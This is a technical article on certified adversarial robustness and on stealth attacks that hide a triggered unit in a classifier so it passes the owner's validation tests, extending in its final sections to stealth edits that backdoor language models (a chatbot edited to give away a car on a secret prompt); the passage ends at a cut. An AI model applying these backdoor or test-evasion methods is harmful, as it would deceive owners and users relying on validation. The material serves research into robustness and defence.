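Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into a certified one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base classifier *f* and make many copies of the input image *x*, adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* gives most often to these copies.

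Suppose there are two labels, and *f* gives the more common one with probability *p*. Then the answer of *g* stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof rests on the worst base classifier that could still produce this vote. When an attacker moves the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The base classifier gives the minority label in a region that holds 1% of the original cloud, and the attacker needs that region to hold half of the shifted cloud. The region gains most from the shift if it consists of the points farthest along the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of 2.33σ from *x*.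 For this classifier, a change of length ‖δ‖ reduces the majority to Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), and no other base classifier with the same vote does worse. With σ = 0.5, the majority falls from 99% to 91% after a change of length 0.5, to 63% after a change of length 1, and to 50% at 1.16.

This argument depends only on the position along δ, so the formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. The same formula predicts a linear model's distance to its boundary from its error rate in noise. Smoothing doesn't change a linear model's decisions, so its certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For any other base classifier, the radius is a guaranteed minimum distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

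With more than two labels, the radius also depends on the probability of the runner-up. If the two most common labels have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the radius is

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from the vote alone. For every longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make *g* give a different answer. A particular smoothed network may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

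### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. They then classify 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower limit for *p*, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If this limit is above one half, they put it into the formula for *R*. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

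The number of copies limits the certified radius even if the base classifier gives every copy the same label. In that case, at the same confidence level, 100 copies certify a radius of 1.5σ, 10,000 certify 3.2σ and 100,000 certify 3.8σ. A million would certify only about 4.3σ.

On a graphics card of the time, certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by moving a picture to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied.

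The base classifier also has to recognise very noisy pictures. In high dimension, normally distributed noise almost never has a length close to zero, so the noisy copies are unlike anything in a training set of clean pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy pictures. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, such training gave little protection to a network that classified each picture once. Smoothing's guarantee comes from adding a vote over noisy copies.

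Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On 500 ImageNet test pictures, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Certified radius (Euclidean) | Noise σ | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing was then the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

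### From a radius to a change per pixel

A guarantee with a Euclidean radius covers both changes concentrated in a few numbers and changes spread over the whole picture. A radius of 1 covers changing one number in the picture by 255 brightness steps, a hundred numbers by about 25 steps each, or a thousand by about 8. If all *n* numbers in the picture change at once, the guarantee covers changes to each of up to the radius divided by √*n*.

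If a change at the radius of 1.16 is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each number changes by 0.021, or about five brightness steps. In an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 numbers, each changes by 0.003, or three quarters of a step, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit picture to represent.

The ImageNet benchmark budget of 4/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table above. The 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for adversarial training at 4/255 therefore covers a much larger set of attacks, but it is not proven.

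### No choice of noise avoids the loss

Normal noise naturally suits the Euclidean norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly good guarantees for other norms. But several papers in 2020 showed that changing the noise can improve the guarantees for the maximum norm very little.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent for each number and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution everywhere, with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the numbers. The noise in the sum largely cancels, leaving a typical size of σ√*n*. An attacker who raises every number by ε raises the sum by ε*n*, with no cancellation. The attack therefore overtakes the noise once ε is around σ/√*n*. The exact result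 is that the certified radius in the maximum norm is at most

(σ / (2√2 · √*n*)) · (1/√(1 − *p*₁) + 1/√*p*₂),

provided that *p*₁ is at least one half.

With *p*₁ = 0.99, *p*₂ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.064 for CIFAR-10 and 0.009 for ImageNet. In this case, noise of this kind can certify at most about three times what normal noise certifies, and the factor of 1/√*n* remains. Some choices are much worse. If the noise in each number is uniform between −*b* and *b*, the limit is 2*b*/*n*, however large the majority. With σ still 0.5, that is 0.0006 for CIFAR-10, or about a seventh of a brightness step.

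Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent (ℓ∞ is the maximum norm). They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the vote shares of the top two labels differ by more than γ. If the attacker could shift the noise cloud enough to change some region's probability by more than γ, a base classifier that chose its label by that region would violate the guarantee. The noise distribution must therefore stay almost the same after every permitted shift.

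In the maximum norm, a shift of ε in every number has a Euclidean length of ε√*n*, and an attacker can choose the signs to produce at least *n*/2 such shifts at right angles to one another. The noise has to be wide enough in all these directions to hide the shift. Adding up the widths by Pythagoras' theorem shows that the average squared length of the noise is at least

(ε²*n*²/800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

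For a fixed ε and γ, the variance of the noise per number must therefore grow in proportion to *n*, and its standard deviation in proportion to √*n*. Blum and colleagues prove that this growth affects at least 99% of the numbers, so the noise can't be confined to a few unimportant pixels. They conclude that, for the maximum norm, smoothing can do little better than certifying a Euclidean radius with normal noise and dividing it by √*n*.

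*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) looks for the best shape of noise for a given set of attacks, and identifies shapes that give the largest radii for inputs on which the vote is barely above one half. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits the 2020 paper with first pointing out that the largest possible certified radius shrinks as the dimension increases. According to the 2024 paper, adjusting the noise level separately for each input doesn't avoid this problem.

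#### Does the loss make smoothing useless?

Certifying a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm with *p* = 0.99 requires normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and 5.2 for ImageNet, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues infer that in high enough dimension the noise will leave the smoothed classifier with no useful information.

That conclusion depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels in an ImageNet picture produces a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and cuts noise of 5.2 to about 0.75. The result has less fine detail but is no noisier than the CIFAR-10 picture. If the larger picture is merely an enlargement, averaging loses no detail, and σ can grow with √*n* while the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues found the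 same relationship for enlarged digits. The guarantee per pixel must shrink when σ is fixed, or when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

The theorems also assume that the certificate uses only the vote under one kind of noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, collect a second vote under different noise, which rules out some of the worst base classifiers. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove that this can certify a Euclidean radius proportional to √*n*, which would make the guarantee per pixel independent of dimension. They claim only that the method "may be able to break the curse of dimensionality". *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise uses one noise for smoothing and another to gather information for the certificate. The method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* smooths in a lower-dimensional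 space and derives a radius for the full picture from the result.

### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues raise a different objection to noise-based certification, such as the method of Cohen and colleagues. In high dimension, random noise almost never crosses a nearby flat boundary. They conclude that such algorithms need exponentially many samples to find even one that changes the model's answer, and that defending a model reliably therefore takes an exponential amount of computation.

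This objection is fair when noise is used to search for rare failures of the original model. Smoothing instead uses noisy copies of the input to estimate how often the original model gives its most common answer. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of samples, not on the dimension of the input. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, a search for failures has found nothing, but smoothing can certify a radius of 3.8σ, the largest possible with that many samples.

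The smoothed classifier's certificate remains valid even if the samples miss an adversarial example, but it gives no assurance about the original model. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer in a sliver right next to the picture, where noise almost never lands. An attacker who moves the picture into the sliver fools the original model. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer, because it takes a vote over noisy copies of the altered picture, almost all of which lie outside the sliver.

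A flat boundary close to the picture can't go undetected in this way. If it lies at a distance of 0.1 and σ is 0.5, about 42% of the noisy copies cross it in any number of dimensions, and the certified radius is at most about 0.1. The length of normal noise grows as σ√*n*, so for a boundary at distance ε, the bound by Sutton and colleagues is about ½exp(−ε²/2σ²), which doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

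The objection does apply to smoothing if the total length of the noise stays fixed. For example, if the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture is 5ε long, its standard deviation σ is 0.09ε in each pixel value. Certifying a radius of ε then means reaching 11σ, which would take about 10²⁹ samples. To keep the number of samples practical, σ has to be at least about a quarter of the desired radius. The base classifier then has to cope with noise far longer than the attack, which lowers its accuracy but avoids the need for an exponential number of samples.

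### Proofs without sampling

Deterministic methods prove robustness from the network's weights. Their certificates hold with certainty, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

One approach passes bounds through the network layer by layer. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input, calculates a range for every unit in the first layer, and continues to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted change can alter the answer.

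The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, suppose two inputs *x* and *y* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes *x* + *y*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes *x* − *y*, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer adds the two, the ranges allow anything from 0.6 to 1.4. The true result is 2*x*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculated range is twice as wide because it ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. Over many layers, this excess can compound until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Other methods keep track of some of these dependencies, or replace the attacker's problem with an easier optimisation problem whose solution may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it.

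Exact verification determines whether an adversarial example exists within the stated distance. Many networks use units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Once we know which units are passing signals and which are blocking them, the network is linear and easy to check. If the attacker's changes could switch 50 units either way, there are up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of units that could switch. Cohen and colleagues report that by 2019 exact methods had handled networks of at most about 100,000 units, and reached that size only with training that restricted what the networks could learn.

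A third family of methods limits the network's sensitivity. If a two-class score is 1.5 and can't change by more than *L* per unit of Euclidean distance, the certified radius is 1.5/*L*. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a value for *L*. With ten layers that can each double a distance, *L* is 1,024 and the radius is only about 0.0015. If no layer can increase a distance, *L* is 1 and the radius is 1.5. Certificates then take very little computation, but the network must learn to separate the classes without amplifying any small difference between inputs.

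In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a small network that another group had trained for deterministic certification. Smoothing a classifier of the same design certified more CIFAR-10 pictures at all but the smallest radii. They attributed the difference to the other network's training, which had driven many of its weights to zero.

### Limits on what training and testing can deliver

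A network may need many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit the data at all. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for noisy labels and data that show concentration of measure, fitting *N* examples in *n* dimensions with low sensitivity takes roughly *N* × *n* parameters. With *P* parameters, the sensitivity *L* is at least of the order of √(*Nn*/*P*). For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, *N* × *n* is about 150 million. By this bound, a network with 1.5 million parameters would be at least about ten times as sensitive as the smoothest possible fit.

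These figures ignore constants, and photographs are much less concentrated than the theorem assumes. If the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, far fewer parameters are required. The theorem fits the observation by Mądry and colleagues that robust networks have to be larger than ordinary ones, but a large network isn't necessarily smooth.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić showed, in Higham's summary, that any way of training a network with a fixed architecture must allow for examples of either inaccuracy or instability. This holds even though stable and accurate networks exist for the tasks in question. A later paper by Bastounis and colleagues, *The boundaries of verifiable accuracy, robustness, and generalisation in deep learning*, describes a large family of tasks for which it is extremely hard, if possible at all, to find such a network and verify that it is stable and accurate.

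Sutton and colleagues note that these results show that some tasks have this problem. They don't show that recognising photographs is one of them. The results are also compatible with certification, which concerns a given model near a given input. A certificate can prove that the model's answer is stable near that input without showing that the model is accurate and stable on all the data it will receive.

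### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers changes within its radius in one norm. If a CIFAR-10 picture has a certified Euclidean radius of 1.16, the certificate covers changing one number from 0 to 1, but not changing two numbers this way, because that change has a length of 1.41. Rotating the picture slightly or adding a sticker can easily exceed the radius, although a person would still recognise the object.

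Each certificate also applies to a single input, so a certified accuracy of 49% describes the pictures in a test set, and every new picture needs its own certificate. In use, the model receives a picture that someone may already have altered. If the certified radius around this picture exceeds the attacker's budget, the original must lie within that radius, so the model would have given the original the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because a certificate proves only that the answer is constant within the radius. The model that Tramèr and colleagues examined kept its certified answers even when small changes had turned one digit into another.

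Finally, a proof of robustness applies only to the exact model it was computed for. The vote counts, layer bounds and sensitivity limits all depend on the model's weights, so an attacker who edits the weights invalidates the existing certificates. The owner can compute new certificates for the edited model, but only around inputs the owner has, and in a stealth attack these don't include the trigger. Even a certificate computed around the trigger would not expose the attack, because it could correctly certify that the attacker's chosen answer is stable.

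## Why can a tampered classifier pass its owner's tests?

An attacker can add to a network a single unit that outputs zero on every input the owner tests and a large number on one input the attacker chooses. The owner can then run a secret validation set through the network and find every output unchanged. In high dimension, a unit pointed in a random direction will almost always output zero on the owner's tests, for the same reason that a single hyperplane can separate a random point from very many others.

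### A unit that stays silent

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features it receives and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights define a direction in feature space, and the weighted sum measures how far an input's feature vector extends in that direction. The threshold sets the position of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. The unit outputs zero for inputs on one side of the boundary and a positive number for inputs on the other.

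In the attack that Tyukin and colleagues analysed in 2020, the extra unit's weight vector points towards the trigger's feature vector. Suppose that all feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1 in 200 dimensions and that the trigger's vector lies close to the surface. The trigger's vector then extends nearly 1 in its own direction. A random feature vector is almost perpendicular to it and typically extends only about 0.07 in that direction. A threshold of about 0.9 therefore keeps the unit inactive for nearly all random feature vectors but lets the trigger activate it. The network adds the unit's output to its score, and the attacker can make the change in the score as large as they want by using larger weights.

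A rectified linear unit outputs exactly zero below its threshold, so an owner who compares scores to the last decimal place finds no difference (ε = 0 in the definition). Some networks instead use sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. These always change the score slightly, but the attacker can make the change as small as they like.

The unit also responds to inputs whose features are close enough to the trigger's, although the effect may be weaker. A slightly altered copy of the trigger can therefore still work.

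### The 2020 bound

The attack passes validation if no validation input reaches as far in the trigger's direction as the unit's threshold. Let *x*′ be the trigger's feature vector and *x*ᵢ the feature vector of a validation input. Tyukin and colleagues require that

*x*ᵢ · *x*′ < γ‖*x*′‖² for every validation input,

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In words, no validation input may reach more than a fraction γ of the distance that the trigger itself reaches. The gap between γ and 1 leaves room for the threshold.

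If *x*′ is a uniformly random point in the ball and the validation set has *M* inputs, this condition holds with probability at least

1 − *M*(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

This is the bound for separating a random point from many others with a flat cut, placed a fraction γ of the way from the centre to the trigger. Each validation input falls on the trigger's side of the cut with probability at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ. By the union bound, the probability that any of the *M* inputs does so is at most *M*(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

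With γ = 0.9, the probability for a single input is at most 1/1.8ⁿ, which gives these results:

| Dimension *n* | Validation inputs *M* | *M*/1.8ⁿ | Guaranteed probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 | none |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | almost 1 |

In ten dimensions the bound is negative, so it leaves open whether the attack would pass or fail. Raising γ towards 1 strengthens the guarantee, but never beyond 1 − *M*/2ⁿ. Raising γ also narrows the gap in which the unit has to switch from silent to fully active, so the unit needs larger weights.

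Passing the test is then almost no evidence that the model hasn't been tampered with. In the 20-dimensional example, an untouched model is certain to pass, and a tampered one has at least a 92% chance of passing. The test still measures how the model performs on ordinary inputs.

Unlike the theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable, the 2020 bound doesn't require spread-out data, because the only randomness in its proof is the attacker's choice of trigger. So choosing validation inputs more cleverly doesn't help the owner unless the choice uses information about the trigger or the altered unit. But the bound assumes that the attacker can find a real input with the randomly chosen features, which can be difficult.

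### How precision can replace dimension

The 2020 bound can't exceed 1 − *M*/2ⁿ because *x*′ is drawn from the whole ball and may fall near the centre, where many validation inputs could lie farther along the trigger's direction than the trigger itself. In the later paper, released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2024, Tyukin and colleagues instead place the trigger's features at a fixed distance from the centre. If this distance is the full radius of the ball, the cut can lie just beneath the ball's surface. It then cuts off only a tiny cap around the trigger, and a validation input can activate the unit only if its features lie in that cap.

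By making the cap smaller, the attacker can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired in any fixed dimension. In three dimensions with 1,000 validation inputs, the 2020 bound guarantees nothing. With the trigger on the surface and γ = 0.99999, the cap covers five millionths of the sphere's surface in terms of directions, so the attack passes with a probability of at least 99.5%. (A trigger whose features lie outside the ball always passes, because a flat cut can separate it from the whole ball.)

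The 99.5% guarantee in the three-dimensional example requires the attacker to find an input whose features match the intended vector almost exactly. The paper measures the error by α, the distance between the intended and actual feature vectors divided by the intended vector's length. An error of one part in ten thousand reduces the guarantee to 89%, and an error of one part in a thousand removes it. The attack unit's weights would also have to be about 10,000 times as large as with γ = 0.9. More dimensions still make the attack easier, because they let the attacker get the same guarantee with a smaller γ and smaller weights.

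An attacker may also want the trigger to resemble an ordinary picture. The paper covers this case by measuring all feature vectors from that picture's features instead of from the centre. Let *R* be a distance from this new starting point within which all the validation inputs lie. The trigger's intended features are δ*R* away from the starting point in a random direction, where δ is at most 1. A smaller δ keeps the trigger's features closer to the picture's, but also brings the cut closer to the validation inputs.

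In the paper's example, *n* is 200, *M* is 2,500, γ is 0.9 and δ is one third. The guaranteed probability of success is 0.105 with α = 0.05 and 0.956 with α = 0.01. An error can tilt the trigger's direction towards a validation input, and the proof allows for the worst tilt. The intended direction therefore has to be at least 76.3 degrees from the direction of every validation input with α = 0.05, but only 73.3 degrees with α = 0.01. Most directions in 200 dimensions are close to 90 degrees apart, so lowering the required angle by three degrees reduces the probability that a given validation input is too close from about 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 57,000.

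### Concentrational collapse

These guarantees hold for any validation set in the ball, even one whose inputs lie in the worst places for the attacker. Most owners draw a random sample, and Tyukin and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. It assumes that the validation features are drawn from a distribution in a ball of radius *R*/2 that also contains the ordinary picture's features. The distribution must also meet a form of the spread-out density condition, in which a smaller ball of radius *r* holds at most *C*(2*r*/*R*)ⁿ of the probability.

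With the same settings as before and *C* = 100, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Error α | Any validation set | Random validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no guarantee | 0.148 |
| 0.15 | no guarantee | 0.533 |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 0.886 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

The bound for any validation set has to allow for inputs that lie in many different directions from the ordinary picture. In that case each input rules out a different set of directions for the trigger, so the attacker's risk grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *M*. Randomly drawn inputs surround a common centre, so the directions they rule out largely overlap. The attack then fails mainly if the trigger's random direction points too much towards that centre, which has a probability that hardly depends on *M*. Otherwise, each validation input has only an exponentially small probability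 of lying beyond the cut.

With α = 0.05 and ten times as many validation inputs, the bound that holds for any validation set would give no guarantee, while the bound for a random set would fall only from 0.990 to about 0.97. Tyukin and colleagues call this "concentrational collapse", because a validation set that is large under one bound is small under the other. To compensate, the owner would need a number of inputs that grows exponentially with *n*.

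The attacker doesn't have to vary all 200 features. If the trigger's features can differ from the ordinary picture's in only five independent directions, the bound for any validation set gives no guarantee at any error level tested, but the bound for a random validation set gives 0.669 with α = 0.01 and 0.326 with α = 0.3. Almost all the remaining risk for α = 0.01 comes from an unlucky choice among the five directions, because the validation inputs' features still spread over 200 dimensions, which makes it very unlikely that any of them lies beyond the cut.

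The bound for random validation sets depends on the density condition, so it again requires an assumption about data that the 2020 theorem avoided. Real features can violate this condition. Any data on a lower-dimensional surface do, and in many networks the feature vectors lie on such surfaces because most features are exactly zero for any given picture.

### What happened in the experiments

The 2020 paper has no experiments, but the later one tests the attack on networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. An attack counted as a success if the tampered network gave the attacker's desired response to the trigger and kept the same outputs on the whole validation set.

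The CIFAR-10 network had 128 features at the layer the researchers attacked, but on average only about nine were active for each picture. Of the 20 attacks that added a unit, 13 succeeded. In the other seven, at least one of the 1,000 validation pictures activated the unit. The 2020 bound gives no guarantee for *n* = 9 and *M* = 1,000, so theory alone would not have predicted this success rate. The triggers looked very similar to the pictures they were based on.

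The MNIST networks had 200 features at the attacked layer, and the researchers used the 109 to 128 that were active for the chosen picture. The validation set contained about 2,475 digits. The researchers either added a unit, as the theorems assume, or replaced an existing one, which keeps the network the same size. They also repeated the attacks with the trigger's features restricted to between 30 and 39 directions.

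| Picture collection | Directions available | δ | Success with an added unit | Success with a replaced unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 9 | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | – |
| MNIST | 109–128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST, fewer directions | 32–39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| MNIST, fewer directions | 30–39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Reducing the number of directions halved the success rate, and doubling δ restored it. Lower precision can't explain the drop, because α never exceeded 0.12 in the runs with 32 to 39 directions but was between 0.18 and 0.44 in the runs with all the active features. The theory predicts the same pattern. With 35 directions, 2,475 validation inputs and no error, the bound for any validation set gives no guarantee at δ = 1/3 but guarantees at least 86% success at δ = 2/3, because the cut lies twice as far from the starting point.

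Replacing a unit is riskier for the attacker than adding one, because the network loses whatever the old unit did. The added units stayed silent in all 20 of the main MNIST attacks, so the three failures with replaced units probably came from this loss. Large networks often have units they don't need. In the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers could remove any one of 85 out of 128 units without changing the network's answers on the validation set. They also trained 100 MNIST networks for each of several layer sizes. More than 90% of the networks with 400 units in the attacked layer could lose a unit without any change on the validation set, as could more than 60% of those with ten.

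The MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from the original digits but were still recognisable. The untampered networks gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as the digit each was based on. Most of the triggers were therefore not adversarial examples for the original network, and the wrong answer came from the added unit.

### How far the experiments support the theorems

Twenty attacks per setting is a small sample. A result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 41% to 85%, and 20 out of 20 shows only that the rate is probably above 83%. The networks were also small, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy of 87.6% was well below the best at the time.

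Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in the experiments were too large for their bounds to apply. In the first MNIST attack, with 112 directions and α = 0.179, each validation input has at most a 15.6% chance of exposing the attack, by their calculation. Over seven inputs, these limits add up to more than 100%, so the guarantee is lost, yet the unit did not activate on any of the 2,475 inputs. Even with no error, the formula gives 0.05% per input, which also adds up to more than 100% over the whole validation set. The experiments show that the attack works better than the bound guarantees, but they don't test the bound closely.

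One likely reason for the gap is that the proof assumes the worst case at every step. It places every validation input at the edge of the permitted ball and assumes the error tilts the trigger straight towards that input. Real features usually lie farther inside the ball, and nothing in particular makes the error point towards a validation input.

Later work makes the small size of the original networks less of a concern. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometry to help owners identify stolen models. The method adds a detector unit with a random direction to a trained model. The unit responds strongly to a secret trigger and hardly at all to natural pictures, so an owner can test a suspicious copy by showing it the trigger and looking for the response. The method needs no training or validation data, and the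 paper extends it from convolutional networks to vision transformers and image generators. Sutton and colleagues prove limits on how often natural inputs could set off the detector and note that these results also apply to stealth attacks. However, the group includes Gorban and Tyukin, so the paper isn't independent confirmation.

The closest independent evidence comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022). Their attack, LoneNeuron, also adds a single unit, but right after the network's first layer. It succeeded every time against eight network designs on five datasets and did not reduce performance on the main task. This confirms that one extra unit can be enough in a range of networks, but it does not replicate the theorems' setting, where the unit lies in a later layer and the outputs on a secret validation set must stay the same.

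### Can real inputs reach the required features?

A network can't produce every possible feature vector. For example, rectified linear units never output negative numbers, so a feature that is currently zero can't decrease. An attacker who picks features at random may therefore find that no picture produces them. The 2020 paper leaves this problem out, but the later one rules it out with an explicit assumption, called input reachability. The theorems hold only if every point on the sphere from which the attacker draws is close to the features of some input.

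Tyukin and colleagues answer that the attacker can use fewer directions. Near almost any picture, small changes to the pixels move the features in a number of independent directions, and can produce any sufficiently short step in the space those directions span. The attacker can draw the trigger's features from this smaller space, but the dimension in the bound for any validation set then drops from the full number of features to the number of reachable directions. In the CIFAR-10 network, it dropped from 128 to about nine. The guarantee also covers only sufficiently short steps, whereas the attack works better with long ones.

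The theorems also don't show how hard it is to find an input with the required features. Tyukin and colleagues assume that a search always succeeds, and report that they had no significant difficulty with this in their experiments. But the errors were often above 0.2, so many of the searches found inputs that were good enough for the attack but not for the guarantee. The experiments also treated pixel values as real numbers, while ordinary image files store whole brightness steps. Rounding a trigger to whole steps would add to the error, and the paper did not measure how much this matters.

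The attacker also needs to know *R*, but only approximately. If the features have known limits, these give an upper bound on *R*. Otherwise, the attacker can estimate *R* from a small sample of similar data. The researchers used 1% of the available pictures. In the 2021 preprint, Tyukin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows an upper limit on *M*, the number of validation inputs. The journal version drops this assumption because *M* affects only the probability of success, not the change to the model.

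### What if the owner keeps changing the tests?

The theorems assume a fixed validation set, but the union bound also covers an owner who tests new inputs every day, as long as the owner chooses them without knowing the trigger. This is because *M* can be the total number of inputs the owner will ever test. With 100 dimensions and γ = 0.9, testing a million new inputs a day for a century would have at most about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of exposing the added unit.

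Changing the tests helps much more if the attacker can use only a few directions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a test set of 1,000 pictures exposed seven of 20 attacks, and a larger or regularly refreshed one would probably have exposed more. But the owner can't know in advance how many tests would be enough.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) addresses testers who can choose each input based on the model's earlier answers. It shows that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from its inputs and outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding a trigger without the attacker's secret key is as hard as forging a signature. This argument relies on forgery being computationally hard. The stealth-attack bounds rely on geometry instead, so they hold however much computing power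 the owner has, but they don't cover an owner who adapts the tests to the altered unit.

Both results apply to an owner who only observes what the model does. An owner with a trusted copy of the model can also compare the parameters directly, which would reveal the change even if it didn't affect the model's outputs on the validation set.

### Why use a stealth attack with write access to the model?

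A stealth attack is useful to someone who wants to control one particular decision while the system otherwise keeps running normally. Someone who can edit a model could cause harm much more simply, such as by deleting it or making it wrong on every input, but the owner would soon notice. Tyukin and colleagues point out that the attacker needs write access only once, because the altered model can then run on fully secure and trusted computers.

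The objection does narrow the threat. An attacker who can also change the owner's records, or alter the program that reads the model's output, doesn't need high-dimensional geometry. The attack matters most when someone controls the model for a while but not the system it will run on, as can happen when models change hands. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers this situation and also plants a backdoor by editing a trained model's parameters directly. It argues that earlier research underestimated backdoor attacks by concentrating on poisoned training data.

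A tampered model may pass its owner's tests more easily when it comes from a supplier. A customer who has only seen the tampered version has no earlier outputs to compare against, and can only check whether its answers are accurate enough. Poisoned models have to pass the same test, which is looser than the one in the definition of a stealth attack.

An attacker may not need permission to edit the model either. SecurityWeek describes an attack called OneFlip, which changes a single weight among hundreds of millions by inducing a fault in the memory of the computer that runs the model. This doesn't noticeably affect the model's ordinary performance. The attacker still has to find a way to run an exploit on that computer. Because OneFlip changes the model while it is running, checking the stored file before loading it would not reveal the altered weight.

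## Does the same hold for language models?

Someone who can edit a language model's weights can make it give a chosen answer to one particular prompt while its answers to nearly all other prompts stay the same. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on three models and proved limits on how often another prompt would activate the edit. The limits depend on how widely the model's features spread out, and they usually spread far less than the number of coordinates suggests. The same kind of edit can also correct a single error, so the paper uses "stealth edits" for all such changes and "stealth attacks" for the malicious ones.

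### From pictures to prompts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. When attacking an image classifier, an attacker can change pixels slightly, see how the features move, and keep adjusting the trigger until it produces the intended features. The attacker can't adjust text this gradually, because there is no token halfway between "car" and "cat".

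Stealth edits reverse the order used in the image attacks. The attacker starts with a prompt and builds the edit around the features the model already gives that prompt. This avoids a weakness of the image attacks, whose triggers often missed the intended features by a wide margin. But the theorems about image classifiers relied on the attacker choosing a random direction in feature space. In a stealth edit, the prompt determines the direction, so the randomness has to come either from the owner's test prompts or from a random choice among possible triggers.

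In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wants a customer-service chatbot to give away a car. The owner might well test the prompt "Can I have a free car please?", so the attacker makes the chatbot answer "yes" when the question contains particular typing errors or follows an unrelated sentence about a giant tortoise. The chatbot still refuses the ordinary request. The owner can't test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens. Anyone who came across the trigger might also mistake the answer for a hallucination, a false or nonsensical statement by a language model.

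### A dimension based on separability

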